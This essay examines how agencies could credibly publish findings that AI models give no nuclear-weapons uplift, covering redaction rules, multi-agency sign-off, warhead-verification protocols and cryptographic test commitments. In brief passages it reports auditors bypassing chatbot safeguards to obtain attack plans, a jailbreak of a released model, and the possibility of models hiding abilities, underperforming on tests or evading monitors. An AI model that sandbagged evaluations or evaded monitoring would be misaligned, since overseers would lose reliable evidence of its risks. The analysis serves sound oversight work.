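The table lists ten facts that would help outsiders judge a rule-out and shows how a classification officer, who decides whether a text contains secrets, might respond to each.

| Fact | Could the officer object? | Version likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Yes, if it names a bottleneck | Kind of government and broad goal |
| Threshold | Yes, to a pass mark | The amount of help, in words |
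| Model version and safeguards | Rarely | Date of the version, refusals on or off |
| Number and type of testers | Yes, to names or rare specialties | Headcount by broad profession |
| Hours | Rarely | Total hours |
| Tools allowed | Yes, to secret software or data | General types of tool |
| Evidence of sensitivity | Yes, if the result is poor | Positive controls caught, out of how many |
| Confidence level | Rarely | A percentage |
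| Dissents | Yes, to the subject of the dispute | Number of dissenters and which way they leaned |
| What would reverse the finding | Yes, if it exposes a gap in the test | A public event, such as a new version |

The question being tested is the hardest of these to publish, because a precise version reveals the bottleneck in developing a weapon. If a broader version is published, such as whether the model would help a country build its first weapon, readers can still see that the test did not cover countries improving weapons they already have.

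The testers' specialties can also reveal sensitive information. If a report showed that half the testers specialized in one metal, a foreign weapons designer could guess where the agency thought a model might help.

Agencies that classify information write guides telling their officials which topics are secret. A guide could list the ten facts as publishable in this broader form, so that an agency need not argue over them after every test. The agency would then fill in the same template whatever the result.

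A form cleared in advance would also let readers learn from what the agency omits. If the guide allows the agency to publish the number of dissenters and the agency leaves it out, readers have good reason to suspect that the number was awkward.

### One test described in two ways

Suppose an agency has tested an invented model called Larch 3. Its attestation might read:

> The Agency has evaluated Larch 3 and found that it does not provide significant uplift to a state nuclear weapons program.

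If a summary statement says only that an agency found no "significant" uplift from a model, readers can't tell whether "significant" means saving a weapons developer a month or ten years. The agency might have spent only an afternoon testing the public version, which refuses weapons questions. Without these details, an outsider who put the chance of dangerous uplift at 20 percent should lower it only to about 16 percent.

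The agency could instead publish this about the same test:

> We asked whether Larch 3 would let a government with a civilian nuclear program but no weapon finish its first weapon at least a year sooner than it could with the open literature and the AI models of 2023. We set that threshold on March 3, before testing began.
>
> The developer gave us the version dated March 20, without the training that makes it refuse. Eight weapons scientists and four language-model specialists spent a total of 1,900 hours with it. They could run code, use simulation software and search the web. They did not retrain the model.
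>
> In 20 other sessions, a weapons scientist secretly answered in place of the model and gave help worth about a year. Our testers recognised 17 of these. They also raised false alarms in 2 of 20 sessions that contained only textbook answers.
>
> Ten testers put Larch 3 below the threshold and two put it above. We are about 85 percent confident in our finding. It does not cover later versions or retrained copies. We will repeat the test if a new version solves a third more of our unclassified physics problems.
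>
> Director of Testing

A reader can now calculate that if the testers' true detection rate is 17 in 20, the chance of uplift falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. But with only twenty sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66 percent, which would leave a 9 percent chance. Both estimates assume that the agency would have reported bad news, and its decision to publish two dissents is some evidence that it would.

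The agency's own doubt, at 15 percent, is larger than either figure, and the limits of the testing may explain why. The testers usually recognised help in the 20 planted sessions, but those sessions did not test whether they could get help out of a model that was holding back. Nobody retrained the model, which a government with a stolen copy could do. The testers worked for about four weeks each, while a weapons program could spend years.

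Readers can also see that a model would pass even if it saved a government eleven months or helped an existing nuclear power design a better warhead. A journalist could check whether the developer was selling the March 20 version, and later ask whether the agency had repeated its test when the physics scores rose.

The agency could still have invented every number, but a leak or a later investigation could expose a false count of dissenters. The claim "does not provide significant uplift" is so vague that almost no discovery could show it to be false.

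### What the rules require

Several sets of redaction rules already apply to developers' public documents. The table compares Anthropic's voluntary policy with California's SB 53 and the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| Rules | Grounds for removing text | What readers learn about the gaps | Who holds the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Law or contract, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, possibly others | Where each one is, usually with a brief reason | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers if the law allows |
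| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Their character and justification, as far as secrecy permits | The developer, for five years |
| EU code of practice | Protection of safeguards and of sensitive commercial information | No duty to mark them | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

Anthropic says its reasons for redacting are "not limited to" its four listed grounds, and warns that many of its explanations will be very general. In July 2026, it added a requirement to show where it has cut text. The same update reduced the staff entitled to read the full report from all employees with regular internal clearance to at least 200. Even before the update, the February report's table of contents listed an "[Appendix redacted]", so readers knew that an appendix existed but not its subject.

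Those 200 employees are a useful check. Anthropic invites them to object if the public version doesn't let readers meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. But the employees would need government clearances to read any passage containing Restricted Data.

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic's nuclear assessments now fall under its framework for this law, so readers could expect either a summary of the nuclear result or a note explaining what Anthropic cut. Either might appear outside the system card.

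The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, but that what counts as a breach is legally unclear.

Signatories to the EU code send a report to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary of it, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Because the code makes an exception for national security law, even the AI Office might receive a report without its nuclear passages.

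None of these rules specifies the details a test report must contain. The STREAM standard, from McCaslin and colleagues, does this for chemical and biological tests and covers most of the ten facts in the earlier table. By that standard, Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5.1 red teaming does well on the model version and the uplift scale, but less well on stating in advance which result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's account of CAISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 would fail on most points because it contains no results.

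Stelling and colleagues assessed an earlier stage, the promises in twelve developers' safety frameworks, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on vague words such as "severe". These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. But a vague threshold weakens every later attestation, since readers cannot tell what "below the threshold" excludes.

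### Findings without the method

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) shows how much an official tester can publish while withholding its method. GAO, which audits for Congress, secretly tested the four most-used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two gave information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms.

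Each plan took less than 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the auditors got around these safeguards every time. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans would work.

In its summary, GAO describes its method only as "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and prints no prompts. It names the four platforms but identifies them in the results only by randomly assigned letters, A to D. It writes "specific hotel and major U.S. city" where a platform had named a target. Later in the report, the auditors re-create one attack timeline with parts redacted.

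Readers can still learn that all four platforms failed quickly against ordinary techniques, but a customer cannot tell which one planned the drone attack. That loss is small, because the platforms did not all receive the same task, so ranking them would have been unfair.

GAO could withhold so much because it was reporting a danger. One working attack plan proves that a platform can supply one, even if many earlier attempts failed. A rule-out depends on the quality of the search, so a tester who found nothing has to say more about the method. GAO's summary also doesn't compare the answers with what the auditors could have found through an ordinary web search, so it is better evidence that the answers were dangerous than that they provided uplift.

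### The incident Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Anthropic removed one incident from it completely, and the public knows something about the missing passage because the company published a complaint about it.

The complaint came from the company's own model, Mythos 5, which had reviewed the draft. It rated the missing incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether Anthropic's models act as their developers intend. It wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the review's first two criticisms in more detail, but the redacted incident was the third.

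Anthropic vouched for the redaction in an unusual way. Readers learn that the incident exists, roughly what it concerns, and that a reviewer with access to internal records wanted to publish some of it. They would learn none of this from an ordinary black box. But the reviewer's objection does not show whether the incident would change an outsider's view of the risk.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's report was modestly good news if the published failures were typical and the redacted ones changed little, but bad news if the company was holding back something worse. He also noticed that the company described its published failures only as a "representative sample". Anthropic could have helped readers judge by stating how many incidents met its standard for inclusion, how many it had described and how many it had withheld.

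In October, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the relevant section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal version, so they may have read about the incident. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Other cuts in the August report are easier to defend. Anthropic admitted that its system for monitoring AI use inside the company misses some activity and can easily be disabled. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also listed ten controls that protect its models from theft and removed caveats about six of them. Readers learn that most of the controls have caveats,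 but the report doesn't reveal to a thief which six. A nuclear agency could similarly report how many of its testers dissented without revealing what they disagreed about.

### Ways a cleared document can still mislead

Whoever chooses the redactions can remove the most damaging passages. In its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic withheld text that would increase misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Under the second criterion, a company has to weigh its own secrets against other people's interest in reading them.

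Even honest labels on redactions can be slightly wrong. METR (2026) checked the five redactions in that report, four of which Anthropic had attributed to intellectual property. One of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. Only someone with the full text could have noticed these problems. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had asked both METR and an internal team to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate, which is a better safeguard than labels alone.

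Government officials often keep more secret than they need to, since they risk more by releasing a real secret than by withholding a harmless fact. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely prove a violation. An officer reviewing a draft line by line may strike out "two testers disagreed" because that is the safer choice. A guide that already lists the number of dissenters as publishable gives the officer less reason to do this.

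Stock wording also makes it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz objected that the terms have no strict definitions. If a nuclear agency cleared twelve models with the same sentence, readers could not tell whether the twelfth had come much closer to the threshold than the first.

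Accounting regulators faced this problem with company audits. For decades, a US auditor's standard report was essentially a pass or fail, in nearly the same words every year. Since 2019, auditors of large listed companies have also had to describe any especially challenging judgments they made and how they dealt with them. A weapons agency could add a similar paragraph to its public statement, for example to explain that its testers found it hard to decide whether the model's ideas were new or just unfamiliar to them.

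Harmless details can also reveal a secret when combined. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb showed that this can happen. Suppose the agency that tested Larch 3 reports adding three explosives specialists to its team for Larch 4. Each statement would be harmless alone, but a foreign reader who compared them could infer which new ability had worried the agency.

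Anthropic's list of security controls has the same weakness. If its next report has caveats on five controls instead of six, and the company has announced an improvement to one of the ten in the meantime, a thief can guess which control used to be weak. Similarly, if three of the companies revealed which of GAO's anonymous letters were theirs, readers could identify the fourth.

A tester can reduce this danger by using the same broad categories every time and checking what outsiders can infer. Anthropic ran a similar check on its monitoring system by asking its models to guess the most important weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, none named the ones Anthropic had withheld. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that aimed to evade monitoring would have a reason not to name them.

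A nuclear agency could give physicists without clearances a draft statement and all its earlier statements, and ask what they could work out from them. The test would have to take place on secure premises before publication, because a correct guess could be Restricted Data.

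## Does approval by several agencies make the finding more reliable?

A detailed public statement about a weapons test may still carry only one agency's signature. The government could instead require several agencies to approve a rule-out before anyone announces it. For nuclear weapons, these might be the NNSA for its knowledge of warheads, CAISI for its knowledge of how to test AI models, and an intelligence agency for its knowledge of what foreign programs can already do. A false rule-out would get through only if all three made a mistake or gave in to pressure. Their interests also differ. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, promotes American exports, while the NNSA's counterproliferation staff would share the blame if a model helped someone build a bomb.

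### How shared errors reduce the benefit

If three agencies each have a probability m of missing real uplift, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability m³. When m is 0.3, that is 2.7 percent.

In practice, the agencies may rely on the same test, data or assumption. Let c be the share of cases in which this common factor decides the result for all of them. In those cases they are right or wrong together, so three agencies are no better than one. The probability that all three miss real uplift is then:

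cm + (1 − c)m³

The table uses m = 0.3. The last column shows how much doubt remains after a rule-out for an outsider who began with a 20 percent estimate, assuming the agencies report everything and raise no false alarms.

| Reviewers | Share of cases with a shared error (c) | All miss real uplift | Uplift still present after a rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | – | 30% | 7% |
| Three agencies | 0 | 3% | 0.7% |
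| Three agencies | 0.1 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Three agencies | 0.5 | 16% | 4% |
| Three agencies | 1 | 30% | 7% |

When c is 0.5, adding a fourth agency lowers the joint miss rate only from 16 to 15 percent. Keeping three agencies and halving c instead lowers it to about 10 percent.

For tests of AI models' nuclear weapons abilities, c is probably high. Only the NNSA and its laboratories could easily write an answer key, so a second agency that used the key would repeat any mistake in it. All the agencies would probably test the same copy of the model, and a model that hid an ability from one agency could hide it from the others.

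US intelligence agencies wrongly agreed in 2002 that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. They relied largely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. Agreement from more agencies would not have made the judgment more reliable unless one of them had a different source.

Agencies may also check different things. If the NNSA judges the physics, CAISI judges the prompting and an intelligence agency judges the baseline, none of them checks another's work. A mistake by any one of them could produce a false rule-out, so the formula does not apply. For it to apply, at least two agencies would have to judge the whole question separately, with their own test questions, and record their answers before comparing them.

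### The yearly letters on American warheads

The United States already collects separate judgments on a secret nuclear question. President Clinton called for a yearly assessment of the country's warheads in 1995, when he committed to a ban on all nuclear test explosions. Congress later wrote the assessment into law.

Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia report on the safety, reliability and performance of the warheads their laboratories are responsible for. The commander of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, writes a separate assessment. All four must say whether the country needs to resume underground test explosions. The directors must also use "red teams" of experts to challenge their own laboratories' conclusions.

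The directors write to the Energy Secretary and the commander writes to the Defense Secretary. The law requires both secretaries to pass the reports to the president "without change", though they may add comments. The president must forward the reports and comments to Congress by March 15. If the president misses that deadline, the four officials must brief the defense committees. Another law forbids anyone, including the president's representatives, to restrain the directors or the commander from giving the president or Congress their own views on the stockpile, or to punish them for doing so.

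A dissent therefore has a protected route to the president and Congress, whereas the dissents dropped from the 2002 Iraq white paper had no such route to the public. But the public cannot read the warhead letters, because they are classified.

The four letters are less independent than they appear. For a Los Alamos warhead, the Los Alamos director judges the nuclear explosive, Sandia's director judges the electronics and other non-nuclear parts, and the commander judges whether the military can depend on the weapon. The laboratories rely on records of the same past explosions and on similar computer codes, so one flaw could affect several letters.

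In a similar system for AI, a weapons laboratory, CAISI and an intelligence agency might each write a letter on every major model. Congress could receive the letters unedited, and the public could learn how many writers agreed. The letters would have to come much more often than once a year.

### One president above every signer

American agencies can make independent mistakes and still all give in to the same political pressure, because they answer to the president. The president can remove the Energy Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the director of the NSA. Trump dismissed an NSA director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the Pentagon did not explain why. The president has less direct control over the laboratory directors, who work for contractors, but the NNSA awards those contracts.

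In the Bayesian model, pressure from above lowers h, the probability that bad news reaches the public. Suppose three agencies make independent errors, but an order from the White House turns one in ten of their positive findings into a rule-out. The doubt left after a rule-out then rises from 0.7 percent to 3 percent. Adding more agencies cannot reduce the 3 percent by much, because the same order would reach them too.

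On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing over the terms of a deal worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon had given the company the previous July. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cited a Washington Post report that the talks came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

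Anthropic said that new contract language, offered as a compromise, would have let the Pentagon disregard the company's safeguards at will. Trump accused the company of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon. He told most agencies to stop using its technology immediately, gave the Pentagon six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the change (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was naming the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The department did so on March 4, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Senator Mark Warner questioned whether careful analysis or politics was driving national security decisions.

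Trump and Hegseth justified the penalties by citing Anthropic's refusal to accept their terms, not a test that Claude had failed. Yet the order also covered the NNSA, which tests Claude for nuclear risks. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Scientists at Livermore also had access to Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The NNSA does not appear to have said whether it continued its tests. If it stopped, a dispute over a military contract ended the only known classified nuclear testing of Claude.

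Two courts later disagreed about the Pentagon's label. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear was about the company's future actions, which no test of the existing model could have settled.

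### The June directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

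Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, Axios reported. The order of events is uncertain. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) says Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says Amazon went to the Commerce Department instead.

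At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use the models, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

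Outsiders saw very little of the evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique had found a few minor, previously known software flaws. At the end of June, it added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

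Officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, since the researchers had asked questions that anyone defending a computer system might ask. She is the best public witness on the report, although Anthropic, a party to the dispute, chose to show it to her.

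After two weeks of talks, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised officials earlier access to future models. OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

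According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is right, the Commerce Department's own testers gave a high rating to safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had judged inadequate. Lutnick said his department had approved Fable 5 "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government". But S&P Global (2026) reported that his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the original order and that no such review was needed.

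Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked who would decide whether to restore access, in a letter released June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department would use the interagency process in export-control law if it planned to apply such controls generally. In August, several senators wrote that even justified interventions can do harm if the standards behind them are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (quoted in CyberScoop).

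The order concerned hacking and was a warning rather than a rule-out. But it shows that the government can stop tolerating a model within three days, based on a private company's report, without asking its own testers to agree publicly. It could reverse a nuclear rule-out in the same way and would have a stronger legal reason not to explain why.

### When the tester is also a customer, regulator or opponent

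The NSA held several of these roles at once in 2026. In April it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, called the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios. The NSA's director sets the hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409. Before Fable 5 came out, the agency was also pushing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cited. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 when the controls were imposed.

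Secret test results are also easy to garble. Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled exercise on internal networks. The public has no document that shows which account is correct.

An outsider should consider which result the tester would have liked. A rule-out is weaker evidence when it comes from a customer that wants to keep using the model, and stronger when it comes from an opponent of the developer, who has a motive to find fault. That motive also makes the opponent's warnings weaker evidence. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 20 percent. A warning from a tester who wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models raises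 that probability to 82 percent, while a warning from a hostile tester who wrongly flags 40 percent of them raises it only to 36 percent.

A regulator that has already cleared a model may be reluctant to admit a mistake. An agency that has worked with the developer may have a similar bias. The NNSA, for example, helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter. In that project the NNSA kept some information classified and Anthropic kept its users' data private, so neither could fully check the other's part.

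These calculations work only if outsiders know what the tester wants. The NSA had reasons both to keep Mythos and to restrict it, and nobody outside can tell which mattered more. In every rule-out, the signing agency could at least state whether it uses the model, has a contract with the developer or is in a legal dispute with the developer.

### Sign-off or consultation

If every agency must sign off, one refusal blocks the rule-out. An official who only has to consult the other agencies can overrule them all. The NSA director's decisions under Executive Order 14409 require only consultation.

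Requiring several agencies to sign off catches more mistakes than relying on one if the agencies work separately. It is also harder to corrupt quietly, because someone has to win over each signer. But it blocks more safe models. If each of three agencies independently raises a false alarm on 10 percent of safe models, at least one will object to about 27 percent of them. The agencies may then bargain over wording until the statement is vague enough for everyone to sign.

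Agencies may also do less work if they expect others to catch their mistakes. In the table, three agencies with m = 0.3 and c = 0.5 miss real uplift 16 percent of the time. If sharing the job makes them careless and m rises to 0.5, they miss it 31 percent of the time, slightly more often than one careful agency working alone.

Consulting other agencies is faster than requiring their approval, which matters when the government has a developer's model for only 30 days. It also makes one named official responsible for an error. But an official who ignores a good objection may never have to explain why, and pressure on that one person is enough to change the result.

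Ordinary export licences combine the two. Under a 1995 executive order, the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments can all review an application. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, and eventually to the president. A similar process for AI models would let one official act quickly while making objections harder to ignore. Kessler's account suggests that the June order bypassed any such process.

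Under either system, the public learns much more if the agencies publish their dissents. Suppose three independent agencies each miss 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and a majority is enough for a rule-out. If the model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before the assessments, a unanimous rule-out lowers that to about 1 percent, but a two-to-one vote lowers it only to 16 percent. An outsider who hears only that "the agencies" cleared the model should estimate about 5 percent, which is too high if the vote was unanimous and far too low if it was split.

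Naming the dissenting agency also helps, because a doubt about warhead physics should count for more from the NNSA than from the Commerce Department, and a doubt about prompting should count for more from CAISI than from the NNSA.

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before publishing dissents. A published dissent, like a poor count of positive controls, could encourage a foreign weapons program to try a cleared model, and a named dissenter could face retaliation. Officials might also soften their objections if they expected them to become public. The agencies could delay publication while the developer adds safeguards, and Congress could protect the signers as it protects the laboratory directors. If a dissent is still too dangerous to publish, the agencies should probably not announce a rule-out.

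## Can a result be checked without revealing the secret?

Outsiders have to trust the people who saw the evidence, however many agencies sign a weapons rule-out. Physicists who work on arms control have tried to replace some of that trust with measurement, so that a country could prove to a rival that an object it is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead without showing how the warhead works. Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead. No state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to confirm to another that a warhead has been dismantled, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). The methods have therefore worked only in laboratories.

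### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a machine that measures a warhead, analyses the data internally and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The country that owns the warhead, called the host, has to be sure that the machine reveals nothing else. The inspector has to be sure that the light depends on a real measurement, because the host will probably have the machine before the inspection and could rig it to show green. It is hard to reassure both sides at once because a modern chip has millions of parts, many too small to see with an X-ray, so neither side can rule out a hidden function.

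The two sides also have to agree on what makes the machine show a green light. They can require certain features of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows which fakes would pass. An AI developer who knew the pass mark in a weapons test would have the same advantage. Cheating is harder if the machine instead compares the object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

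### The marbles and the warhead

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the buckets in every pair match, the tenth pair probably matches too.

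Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob still can't work out what that number was, because he never knew how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair until last.

The same three scientists published the idea in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In the warhead version, neutron detectors replace the buckets, and neutrons that pass through the warhead replace the marbles. The host secretly preloads each detector with a "negative" of the genuine warhead, so the preload and the neutrons should always add up to the same total.

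Suppose the two sides agree on a total count of 1,000 at every spot. At one spot a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 400 to the count, so the host preloads 600. At another it adds 700, so the host preloads 300. The inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere, which is what the detectors would show if no warhead were there, and so learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake adds 500 at the first spot, the total there is 1,100. Random variation would usually be about 30, so the inspector would notice the extra 100.

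The host might try to cheat by preloading the negative of the fake. But the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the template and which behind the test object, so a cheating host has to guess correctly every time. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. A wrong guess can also leak information about the warhead, because the preload no longer cancels the measurement, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

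### What the experiments achieved

The 2014 paper relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built the system and tested it on metal cubes (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles that people can count, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. However, fast neutrons do not fully distinguish isotopes, the different forms of one element, so a host might be able to substitute plutonium from a power reactor for the weapons-grade kind.

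In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at particular energies. The host hides the warhead's absorption pattern by adding a metal filter whose composition the inspector doesn't know. Kowitt and colleagues kept the filter and replaced the computer with about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The inspector receives only two counts, one taken when uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one when it does not.

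| Experiment | Stand-in for the warhead | Fakes it caught | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues, 2016 | Aluminium and steel cubes | Three of four clearly, the fourth less so (p = 0.013) | Other angles, other neutron energies, nuclear materials |
| Engel and Danagoulian, 2019 | Molybdenum and tungsten | Wrong mixtures in about five minutes each, and a wrong shape after rotation | Uranium, plutonium |
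| Kowitt and colleagues, 2026 | Highly enriched uranium | Depleted uranium, by six standard deviations | Plutonium, wrong or realistic shapes |

The inspector must still trust the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that inspectors supply several copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. By their formula, a rigged device has about a 2 percent chance of going undetected with ten copies. They left open how to check the rest of the apparatus, including the detector, its cables and the neutron source.

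The template is a bigger problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the measurements are useful only if the template is authentic. If the host supplied a fake template, identical fakes would pass. Engel and Danagoulian propose that inspectors arrive at a missile base unannounced and choose a deployed warhead at random as the template. Both sides would then guard it under seal until it reached the laboratory. Inspectors would trust the template because a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles, and no instrument could give them that assurance.

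### Fixing an AI test in advance

A tester of AI models can borrow part of this method. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Before receiving a model, an agency could publish the fingerprints of its questions, answer key, grading rules and pass mark. Afterwards, a cleared reviewer would calculate the fingerprints of the files the agency used and announce whether they matched. A match would prove that the agency hadn't dropped a question or changed the pass mark after seeing the model's answers.

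The agency should add a long random string to each file before publishing its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could work out the contents of a file that says only "pass mark: 60 percent" by calculating the fingerprint of every possible pass mark and seeing which one matches. The agency would also have to record the fingerprints in a public log that nobody can edit, and report a result or an explanation for every entry. This would expose an agency that published the fingerprints of twenty different tests and mentioned only the one that gave a convenient result.

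### Running a secret test on a secret model

A fingerprint of the test does not show which model the agency tested. The developer also has to give the agency access to the model without letting anyone copy its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The agency has to hide its questions from the developer, because *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that the developer could train the model to underperform on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing neglect the testers' privacy in particular.

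A secure enclave is a locked area inside a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a fingerprint of the software running there, using a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Before sending in the model and the questions, both encrypted, the developer and the tester each check that the signature is genuine and that the software is what they agreed on. The software then runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

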